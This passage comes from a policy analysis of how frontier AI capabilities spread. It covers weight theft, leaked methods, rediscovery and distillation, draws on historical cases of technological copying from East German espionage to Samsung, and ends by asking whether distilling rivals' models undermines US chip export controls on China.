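| Stolen weights | Parameters | The whole model | Immediate | To run the model | Can guard them, can't recover them | Some, as a teacher or starting point |
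| Open release | Parameters | The whole model | Immediate | To run the model | Can only withhold later models | Some, as a teacher or starting point |
| Stolen or leaked methods | Know-how | From one trick to a full recipe | A training run, perhaps three months | Nearly all of it | Hard to stop, can't reverse it | A lot |
| Researchers changing jobs | Know-how, including unwritten skills | Whatever the person knows | Months | Nearly all of it | Only partly, through pay and contracts | A lot |
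| Published papers | Know-how | Whatever the authors include | A training run | Nearly all of it | Can stop publishing | A lot |
| Rediscovery | Knowledge that something works | Varies | Four months for o1, seven for AlphaFold 2 | Training and experiments | No | A lot |

### Stealing a model

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run and alter the model as freely as someone who downloads an open one. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed 38 methods an attacker might use, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. The list includes distillation, as a way to mimic the weights without taking them.

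Someone who steals a model doesn't need the compute that went into training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for processing a thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The stolen model would also keep the factual knowledge that distilled students often lack. The thief could see its full probabilities and hidden reasoning, and so could use it as a teacher in the kinds of distillation that don't work through an API.

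But the thief would have only one model. If the frontier kept rising by 14 ECI points a year, someone who stole the best model would be 7 points behind six months later, unless they improved it or stole another.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. Level 1 should stop an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible". The speaker in an undated FAR.AI talk, *Security*, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders. If that is still roughly right, a determined intelligence agency could probably steal a frontier model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task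 Force, which is trying to turn level 5 into a standard companies can adopt.

RAND counts one definite and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

Large weights take longer to steal if the defender limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. At one megabit a second, copying them would take about 260 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

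### Stealing or learning the methods

Training methods contain much less information than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, notes that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak in a casual conversation at a party. It lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge but not distillation, presumably because a model's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it.

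Experts in the study thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit some of these routes, including exposed passwords and former employees. To protect against the strongest attackers, a company might ban remote work on its most sensitive methods, restrict researchers' travel and house them on site. Few researchers would accept these rules, and imposing them would probably slow the company's own progress.

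Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods are worth more than any single model, because the recipient can use them in successive models. They also stress that a stolen recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to use it.

We can roughly compare the value of methods with that of distillation by how much compute each saves. The study cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an almost threefold reduction each year. If a follower's methods were a year out of date, obtaining all of the leader's would therefore cut its compute needs about threefold. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts them by a similar amount, "several times". However, its newer estimate of software progress is tenfold a year, which would mean that the methods save more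 compute.

Companies used to publish much of this knowledge. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. It concludes that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies. DeepSeek has since published its method for training reasoning models, so this conclusion fits leading American companies better than the industry as a whole.

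Hiring probably doesn't favour followers. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. It adds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A single recruit can still bring a follower valuable knowledge, including a sense of which experiments aren't worth running.

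### Working it out independently

DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1 first appeared. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. For the o1 figure, it assumes that the model started from GPT-4o and that its later training took comparatively little compute.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice. When OpenAI sold a model that reasoned at length before answering, it inevitably showed its competitors that this worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one developer succeeds, others know the goal is achievable and put more effort into it.

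Independent rediscovery doesn't fully explain the spread of reasoning models, because rivals could also query o1, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers openly did. But R1-Zero's results suggest that DeepSeek could have come close to o1's performance in maths without using its outputs.

Academic researchers nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system, within seven months, which is closer to pure rediscovery. Compute may not have been much of an obstacle. Pilz and colleagues put an earlier AlphaFold at about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. By Epoch AI's estimate, R1 took 40,000 times as much compute as that early AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 was a different system, but if it needed anywhere near as little compute, a university group with the right ideas would have enough to test them.

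A university group could not do the same with a frontier language model today. Both examples are also famous successes, and failed attempts to reproduce a breakthrough attract less attention. The examples show that a method sometimes stays secret for only months, but we can't infer from them how long secrecy typically lasts.

### Wider access and higher performance

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which applied it to methods that need less data. The **access effect** is that a given capability costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders improve too. If fₜ(i) is the performance that an investment of i dollars buys in year t, then

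fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i) for every i.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each training run, a follower $100 million and a small laboratory $1 million. Reaching a certain capability costs $10 billion at first, and the cost falls tenfold every year. The leader reaches it after one year, the follower after two and the laboratory after four. By then the capability is widely available, but the leader is still ahead because its $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $1 trillion three years earlier.

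Real costs have fallen quickly too. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

A published method produces both effects, because the leader can read the paper too. Distillation from a rival's model mostly produces the access effect. The follower reaches an existing capability sooner, while the leader gets only the fees for the queries. Distillation can therefore narrow a gap that equally shared methods would leave in place. Pilz and colleagues leave this out of their basic model by assuming that developers can use only the models they train themselves, though they later discuss APIs, released weights and espionage as exceptions.

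They also describe how a leader can lose its advantage without any copying. Followers catch up on a task when the leader has no room left to improve. For example, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps with that task any more. The same may happen soon for routine office work, but probably much later for research or hacking.

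### When the channels combine

A developer can benefit from distillation without querying the teacher. If Moonshot distils Claude into Kimi and releases Kimi's weights, anyone can download the capabilities it gained, including companies that Anthropic has banned. Closing Moonshot's accounts would not stop these downloads. Kimi may also be easier for others to distil than Claude was for Moonshot, because anyone with a model's weights can compute its full output probabilities.

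Chinese developers can build on one another's models in the same way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States.

American developers benefit too, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's outputs to train its open-weight model Inkling. It also adopted a design from DeepSeek-V3 that activates only part of the model for each token, according to *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*.

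The data from Kimi was only a small part of Inkling's training. Raschka explains that Thinking Machines pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens and used data from open-weight models, including Kimi, only to begin post-training. Most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, for which the company collected more than 30 million attempts.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT and Claude. Sequoia, which invests in startups, wants American frontier companies to sell training rights to approved developers. It cites figures showing that 1% of new adaptations of open models were based on Alibaba's Qwen models in January 2024, and 69% in February 2026. These figures don't measure how much people use each adaptation.

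China could close this channel for future models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they have announced no final policy. American companies would keep the versions they had already downloaded but would need another source of better ones.

### What would followers do without distillation?

Providers are unlikely to stop distillation completely. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that they may be able to block direct campaigns fairly simply, but would find it much harder to stop followers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

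If providers did succeed, followers would probably turn first to legal substitutes. Those well behind the frontier could use open-weight models as teachers. That would help Moonshot less, because its Kimi K3.1 Pro was already the best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. To keep improving, Moonshot would need more reinforcement learning, more examples from human experts and better methods, all of which take longer than buying answers. Reinforcement learning also needs chips, so demand for smuggled or rented compute would probably grow.

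Theft would also become more attractive if companies could no longer buy a frontier model's answers, especially to a company with enough chips to run such a model but not enough to train one. A company that can buy the answers for a small fraction of its research budget has little reason to risk stealing the weights. But few companies could easily switch to theft, because stealing well-guarded weights may take the resources of a state, while buying answers takes money and accounts.

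*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues more generally that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves demand into channels that are harder to observe. The paper's evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This makes some displacement plausible, but it doesn't show how much theft would replace distillation if distillation were restricted. Some followers might progress more slowly instead.

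If theft did increase, training methods would be an easier target than weights. Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded machines, but researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave.

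## What does the history of copying technology suggest?

Imitators have usually needed less time and money than the innovators they followed. Far fewer have overtaken those innovators, and the ones that did were by then doing substantial research of their own.

### What imitators save

For their classic study *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries how much it had cost to imitate 48 new products legally, and how long it had taken. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long (Mansfield 1984, *R&D and Innovation*). The costs include research, prototypes, factory equipment and the start of marketing. The time runs from the imitator's first research to the day its product went on sale.

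Patents usually added little to the cost of imitation. They raised it by less than 20% for 23 of 33 patented products, though they at least doubled it for six. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

Suppose an AI company takes a year to develop a model, and a rival starts to copy it on the day it comes out. If copying takes 70% as long as development, Mansfield's figure, the copy would arrive a little over eight months later, slightly more than the best followers' recent lag on difficult tasks. The one-year figure is invented, and real rivals start work before a release. But a lag of months doesn't prove that AI is unusually easy to copy, because the lag may be short mainly because AI companies develop new models quickly.

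Low costs also don't show whether a follower distilled the leader's model. Epoch AI guesses that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year. If so, matching a model six months after its release takes about 68% less compute than the original did. A follower that learned of the better methods would save that much without using any of the leader's outputs. Mansfield's imitators saved only about 35% of the original cost in total.

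### What East Germany gained from spying

Until 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants obtained in the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to measure the spying's effect on productivity. East Germany spied on Western industry largely because Western export controls kept it from buying advanced technology, so its spying is a closer parallel to distillation than most industrial espionage is.

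The method appears in more detail in an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017). They sorted the database's 189,725 items by industry and calculated the productivity of 16 industries in both Germanies, meaning how much each produced from given amounts of labour and equipment. They then estimated

change in log(West's productivity / East's productivity) = β × (information received / East German output) + controls.

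The change in the gap is measured over three years, and the information arrived in the three years before that. The control variables include the initial gap and each side's patent applications. A negative β means that the gap shrank more, or grew less, after an industry received more stolen information. In the 2017 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

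The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. To test for this, Glitz and Meyersson used only the changes in the information flow that came from long-serving informants or from informants who stopped reporting. The estimated effect became larger. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted West Germany's productivity gap with 18 other developed countries, which never received it, and found that it did not.

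The 2020 version concludes that without espionage, East Germany's productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. An actual share of 40%, for example, would have been just under 35%. The 2017 version found a smaller overall effect but a large one in electronics. East Germany was still far behind in that industry in 1989, with a gap of 416%, but without the spying the gap would have been 562%.

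Most of the benefit came from a small number of very good items. Of the items it assessed, the Stasi rated only 2.8% "very valuable". Industries already closer to the West German frontier also gained more. Both findings probably apply to distillation, in which case a strong developer such as Moonshot gets more from the same answers than a weak one.

Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research, since industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. The real loss may have been smaller, because patents are an imperfect measure of research and a firm working from stolen designs has less to patent. In a report quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, Meyersson nevertheless calls espionage a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

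The country's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip shows why. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Informants delivered a chip in June 1988 and the technology for making one that September. That same month the company showed its own first chips to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, but it never managed to mass-produce them.

### Bombers, computers, cotton and memory chips

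Other attempts to copy foreign technology had very different results.

| Original | Copy | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's cotton-spinning machine, Britain, 1769 | Samuel Slater's machines, Rhode Island, 1790 | 21 |
| B-29 bomber, US, first flight 1942 | Tu-4, Soviet Union, first flight 1947 | 5 |
| IBM System/360 computers, US, 1964 | Soviet bloc's ES series, about 1972 | 8 |
| IBM System/370 computers, US, 1970 | Second ES series, late 1970s | 7–9 |
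| 64-kilobit memory chip, US and Japan, late 1970s | Samsung's version, South Korea, 1983 | about 4 |

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is an unusually pure case of copying. After three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, Stalin ordered an exact copy, and engineers took one aircraft apart and measured the pieces. They still had to make many decisions themselves, because Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses that didn't match the American ones, and the Tu-4 used Soviet engines and guns. The project succeeded because the Soviet Union already had a large aircraft industry. The Tu-4 could carry the first Soviet atomic bombs, but seven months after its first flight, Boeing flew the B-47, a jet bomber. The Soviet Union developed its own jet bombers to compete with the B-47.

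**The Soviet bloc's computers** followed IBM for longer. In the late 1960s its governments agreed to build a family of machines, the ES series, compatible with IBM's System/360, largely so they could run the large body of software already written for it. East German engineers had already acquired and reverse-engineered a 360. But Glitz and Meyersson cite a figure of only 80 to 100 computers a year for the Dresden manufacturer Robotron in 1973, far fewer than IBM made. By the time the first ES machines appeared, IBM had moved on to the System/370, and copying that took about as long again. The programme also drew resources away from original Soviet designs such as the BESM-6. Whether those would have done any better is still disputed.

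**British cotton machinery** left the country despite laws against exporting it and against the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, sailed for America in 1789. Merchants in Rhode Island already owned spinning machines based on Arkwright's, but couldn't get them to work properly until Slater rebuilt them. Glitz and Meyersson quote the historian Doron Ben-Atar on the American agents who searched Britain for workers as well as machines. The United States eventually became the leading industrial power, but Britain remained the largest exporter of cotton goods into the twentieth century.

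**Samsung** is the clearest case of an imitator that took the lead. It licensed the design of its first memory chip from the American company Micron and hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. It narrowed the gap with each generation of chips, and in 1992 it developed a 64-megabit chip before anyone else. By 1993 it was the world's largest maker of memory chips. It had invested heavily in its own research and kept building factories when the market was weak. Unlike East Germany, it could also legally buy production machinery from the same foreign suppliers as its competitors.

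### Has copying become harder?

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers have an advantage because they can borrow technology that others paid to develop. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this advantage has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. An imitator needs access to foreign knowledge and an industrial base that can use it, and growing complexity has made both harder to obtain. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s.

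Their example of easy copying is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all others obsolete in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still matched the ship within three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp and the German chemical industry could apply what they knew to armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British and German guns were about equally accurate.

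Gilli and Gilli's example of hard copying is China's J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China had obtained an American F-117 that crashed in Serbia. The J-20 still took about 20 years to enter service, as long as the American F-22 had, so in Mansfield's terms the imitator saved no time. Gilli and Gilli also judged the J-20 inferior. It cost $100–120 million, 16–30% less than the $143 million F-22, though Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14–20%, which doesn't match their prices. China also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and one engine exploded in a ground test.

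Stolen designs fall short because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, which means people gain it from experience and can't fully write it down. Even the original maker can lose it. In the 1980s, the United States used a material in nuclear warheads that it later tried to reproduce, but most of the staff who knew how to make it had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

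In an interview, Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, the Gillis say the most common objection to their argument is that a sufficiently determined government will find a way. They reply that some techniques take decades of practice, however much a government wants them. That was a good answer about engines in 2019, but later evidence only partly supports it. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, reports that the gap in engines has started to narrow, though China still has much to do. Trimble, in *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?*, lists areas where China has moved ahead, including an air-to-air missile with a longer range than its American counterpart and a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon. A country can evidently trail in one difficult technology for decades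 while taking the lead in another.

In Penn Today's *China's beating the U.S. to market on combat drones*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who replied to Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (2019), calls Chinese copies of American drones a reminder that American military leadership "is not inevitable". A copy can also matter without matching the original. Testimony to a US congressional commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, describes most Chinese weapons as worse than the best Western ones but good enough for many buyers, and much cheaper. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) adds that the Chinese military puts most of its technical effort into absorbing inventions from elsewhere. The military presumably wouldn't do so if the results were as poor as the J-20 case suggests.

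### How well the precedents fit distillation

The biggest difference between a frontier model and a captured bomber is that the model can explain its work. Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A rival can ask Claude to repair ten thousand faulty programs and explain each repair, and so obtain a written record of a skill that a human programmer might take years to pass on. But this doesn't give the rival Anthropic's skill at building Claude, which spreads mostly through people, as Slater's knowledge did.

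Complexity is also less of an obstacle to copying a model than to copying an aircraft. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth fighter visible to radar, whereas a student model that gets 3% more answers wrong is only slightly worse. The follower doesn't have to work out what each of the teacher's billions of parameters does, because training finds suitable parameters for the student automatically. Precision matters more for agents, which may be one reason followers lag further behind on long tasks. Gilli and Gilli expected artificial intelligence to make weapons harder to copy, but they were writing about the difficulty of building it into weapons, which a military that distils a good model still faces.

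Once a follower has trained a student model, making another copy costs almost nothing. The nearest precedent is the smuggling of silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century. According to Glitz and Meyersson, two monks smuggled the eggs, and the Byzantine Empire soon had its own silk industry. Silkworms can multiply and a model's parameters can be copied, so the example best fits stolen or openly released weights. Distillation takes more work because the follower has to train its own model. Production capacity also still matters, because every copy needs chips to run on.

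Soviet submarine propellers are a better guide to what happens when a country has the knowledge to make something but lacks the equipment. John Walker's spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its submarine propellers so quiet, but Soviet machine tools weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, with controls from a Norwegian firm. Its submarines became quieter, though how much the machines contributed is disputed. AI developers that combine distillation with smuggled or rented chips would be doing much the same thing.

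The Soviet bloc's copying of IBM computers is the closest match for the size of the gap over time. The copies benefited from IBM's existing software much as a student model benefits from a teacher model's answers, and each generation lagged IBM's by about as much as the one before. AI develops much faster, but for leaders as well as followers, so shorter cycles alone don't close the gap. An important difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic can at least try to cut a rival off from their next model, whereas IBM couldn't recall the machines and manuals the Soviet bloc already had.

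China's AI companies show less sign of East Germany's other problem, the neglect of its own research. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish inventions that American developers adopt, and they compete with each other for customers, which East German state firms didn't have to do. They might invent more if they couldn't distil, but nobody has measured this. On research alone, they look more like Samsung in the 1980s than like Carl Zeiss Jena. But Samsung could buy the best production machinery, while Chinese AI developers can't legally buy the newest American chips.

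## Does distillation defeat chip export controls?

Distillation weakens chip export controls, but so far it doesn't seem to defeat them. Chinese developers, including companies accused of large-scale distillation, still describe a chip shortage as their main problem. It is hard to be sure, because some of these companies have rented the restricted chips abroad or allegedly smuggled them in.

### Can answers stand in for chips?

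Distillation might be a substitute for chips. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on chips that a Chinese company can't legally buy, then sell access to the models. Export controls cover the chips but not the models' answers, so a Chinese company could get some of the benefit of the chips by training its own model on those answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, calls distillation a "software-layer adaptation" to restrictions on hardware.

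Distillation might instead be a complement to chips. The follower still needs chips to train the student, improve it through reinforcement learning and serve it to customers, so a shortage limits how much it can gain from the teacher's answers.

Suppose a follower's own chips supply 40 units of compute, and training on a teacher model's answers lets it match a developer that uses 100 units without distillation. The answers could be a substitute for compute, adding a fixed 60 units, or a complement to it, multiplying the follower's own compute by 2.5.

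| Situation | Substitute: own compute + 60 | Complement: own compute × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cut | 100 | 100 |
| Chips halved | 80 | 50 |
| Answers cut off | 40 | 40 |
| Chips halved and answers cut off | 20 | 20 |

Cutting off the answers causes the same loss in both columns, so it can show how valuable the answers are but not whether they replace chips. Cutting chips while distillation continues is more informative. At Epoch AI's best guess of fiftyfold yearly growth in effective compute, the fall from 100 to 80 with substitutes would add about three weeks to the follower's lag, and the fall from 100 to 50 with complements would add about two months. The follower should also behave differently, because it can replace lost chips by buying more answers if the two are substitutes, whereas if they are complements, losing half its chips also halves its gain from the answers, from 60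 units to 30.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold. This estimate treats the teacher model's answers as a complement to compute, because they multiply the value of whatever compute the follower has. In real training, the answers are probably partly a complement and partly a substitute. They can replace some of the trial runs a follower would need to find good data, but the follower still needs compute to serve its customers.

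Generating the answers used in distillation takes relatively little compute, although Lambert's February Interconnects essay calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If Claude uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a number Anthropic doesn't publish, the 230 to 575 billion tokens that Moonshot may have taken by September would have needed roughly 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A cluster of 750 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could do that in two to five days. Generating text is less efficient than training, but even at a tenth of that speed it would take less than seven weeks. The answers are valuable mainly because of the training and experiments that went into Claude beforehand.

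### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally buy. BIS, the US export control agency, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to close this gap by 369–22, but as of May the Senate had not passed it, according to Anthropic.

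BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of the remote-access loophole. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the equivalent as about 330 of the newer B200s.

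Morrison Foerster explains that data centres networked to share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work across linked sites. Owners of chips already abroad also need a licence to start using them for such customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, so some of this business may continue. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

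Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and quotes an expert who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

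A cluster just below the threshold is enough for a lot of distillation. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about two hours to fine-tune DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers, and about five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which used the similar H800. Research takes much more compute. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the $141 million MiniMax spends yearly on research compute would pay for about 8,000 chips running all year, over ten times the threshold. The rule should hardly affect a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model, but it could seriously disrupt one that builds its own.

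### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot is the closest thing to a test of whether distillation defeats chip export controls. According to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Sources told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027.

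If each release needs a fixed amount of compute, doubling the interval between releases means losing about half the compute. That fits the complement column well. In the substitute column, a follower with no chips would still keep 60 of its 100 units. Nobody believes substitution is that complete, but Moonshot evidently doesn't expect to make up for lost chips by buying more answers.

This is only a forecast, however, and the sources are anonymous. Moonshot was also losing access to Claude and GPT at about the same time, so it had fewer good answers to train on. A longer interval doesn't necessarily mean proportionally slower progress, since a model that takes a year to build may be a bigger improvement than one that takes six months.

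Executives at Chinese companies say similar things. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China would be "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose its quotations to support stricter controls, but these executives had little reason to help that campaign, and Liang could have said that clever engineering made the chips unnecessary.

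A chip shortage can also limit a lab after training. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API after releasing R1, presumably because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use the model.

The opposite test, cutting off answers while chips remain available, has only just begun. The new chip rule makes the two early cases, Moonshot's change of teachers and the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, hard to interpret. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) predicted in June that ending distillation would not massively hamper Chinese companies. It describes synthetic data from frontier models as an excellent way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main driver of the companies' progress. If that is right, distillation's effect is too small to defeat the chip controls, whether or not answers can replace chips.

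Alibaba's reported conduct also loosely fits the idea that distillation and chips are complements. Anthropic's largest distillation allegation is against Alibaba, and the Financial Times reports that the company also trains its leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. If model answers were a good substitute for chips, a company collecting so many answers would have less reason to use restricted chips abroad. But Alibaba is very large and may simply use more of both.

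### How many chips does China have?

If China could make enough good chips itself, the controls would fail without any distillation. The published estimates measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chip output, 2025 | 200,000 chips | AI Frontiers, citing the US commerce secretary |
| Downgraded Nvidia chips that China legally imported, 2024 | About 1 million chips | AI Frontiers |
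| Chips Huawei obtained from Taiwan's TSMC through a shell company, until 2024 | Over 2 million chips | AI Frontiers |
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's, 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's processing power | Anthropic |
| The same comparison, 2027 | 2% | Anthropic |
| Share of the world's high-end AI compute | US 74%, China 14% | Just Security, citing the Federal Reserve |

The 4% figure compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's in one year. China's total compute is larger than this suggests, because it also includes older chips, imports and chips from other Chinese makers. The ratio could fall to the projected 2% without any drop in Huawei's output, for example if Nvidia's doubled.

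Anthropic cites another study, which estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Federal Reserve's shares give a ratio of about five to one. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, but China has far less compute in both.

Huawei faces supply problems as well as design problems. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it can't yet produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* is more cautious about dismissing Huawei. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about chip production. He said he was leading a network of over 2,000 companies that aimed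 to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028.

China is short of AI chips, yet in July 2025 AI Frontiers mentioned media reports that up to 80% of those it has might be unused. It suggests that bad management by state-owned firms may be partly responsible. It also raises the possibility that some firms bought chips for political reasons, but calls the evidence for this weak. Chips in poorly run provincial data centres are little help to Moonshot, which needs thousands working together reliably. But if the reports are roughly right, putting the idle chips to use could give Chinese developers much more compute without new imports.

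### Smuggling, rental and loopholes

CSIS, which thinks the chip controls can still work, gives good reasons to doubt that DeepSeek's R1 proved they had failed. Many commentators took R1 as proof of this when DeepSeek released it in January 2025.

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia could slow the connections on its existing A100 by blowing tiny fuses after manufacture, and legally sell the result as the A800. It also made some design changes to the H100 and sold it as the H800. Both were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were available. The government realised its mistake within two months but didn't ban the A800 and H800 until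 October 2023.

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. Its parent hedge fund had also bought over 10,000 A100s before the controls began. So R1 shows what a very good team could do with plenty of nearly first-rate chips, but it is little evidence of what happens when those chips are no longer available.

Smuggling and rental raise the same question about later models. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Just Security, which also reports that Chinese companies have physically carried their training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba,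 according to a headline in The Business Times.

Outsiders can't tell for certain from a model whether its developer evaded chip export controls. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had done so, and calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on the chips it claimed to have used. But the paper also says that inferring the hardware from a result is very hard.

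Hidden chips make distillation look more powerful than it is. In the invented example, suppose the follower has 40 units of its own compute but an observer thinks it has only 20. If the follower produces a model worth 100 units, the observer will conclude that the answers contributed 80 units instead of 60, or multiplied the follower's compute by five instead of two and a half. People who want to show that controls are useless and people who want a crackdown on distillation can both make this mistake.

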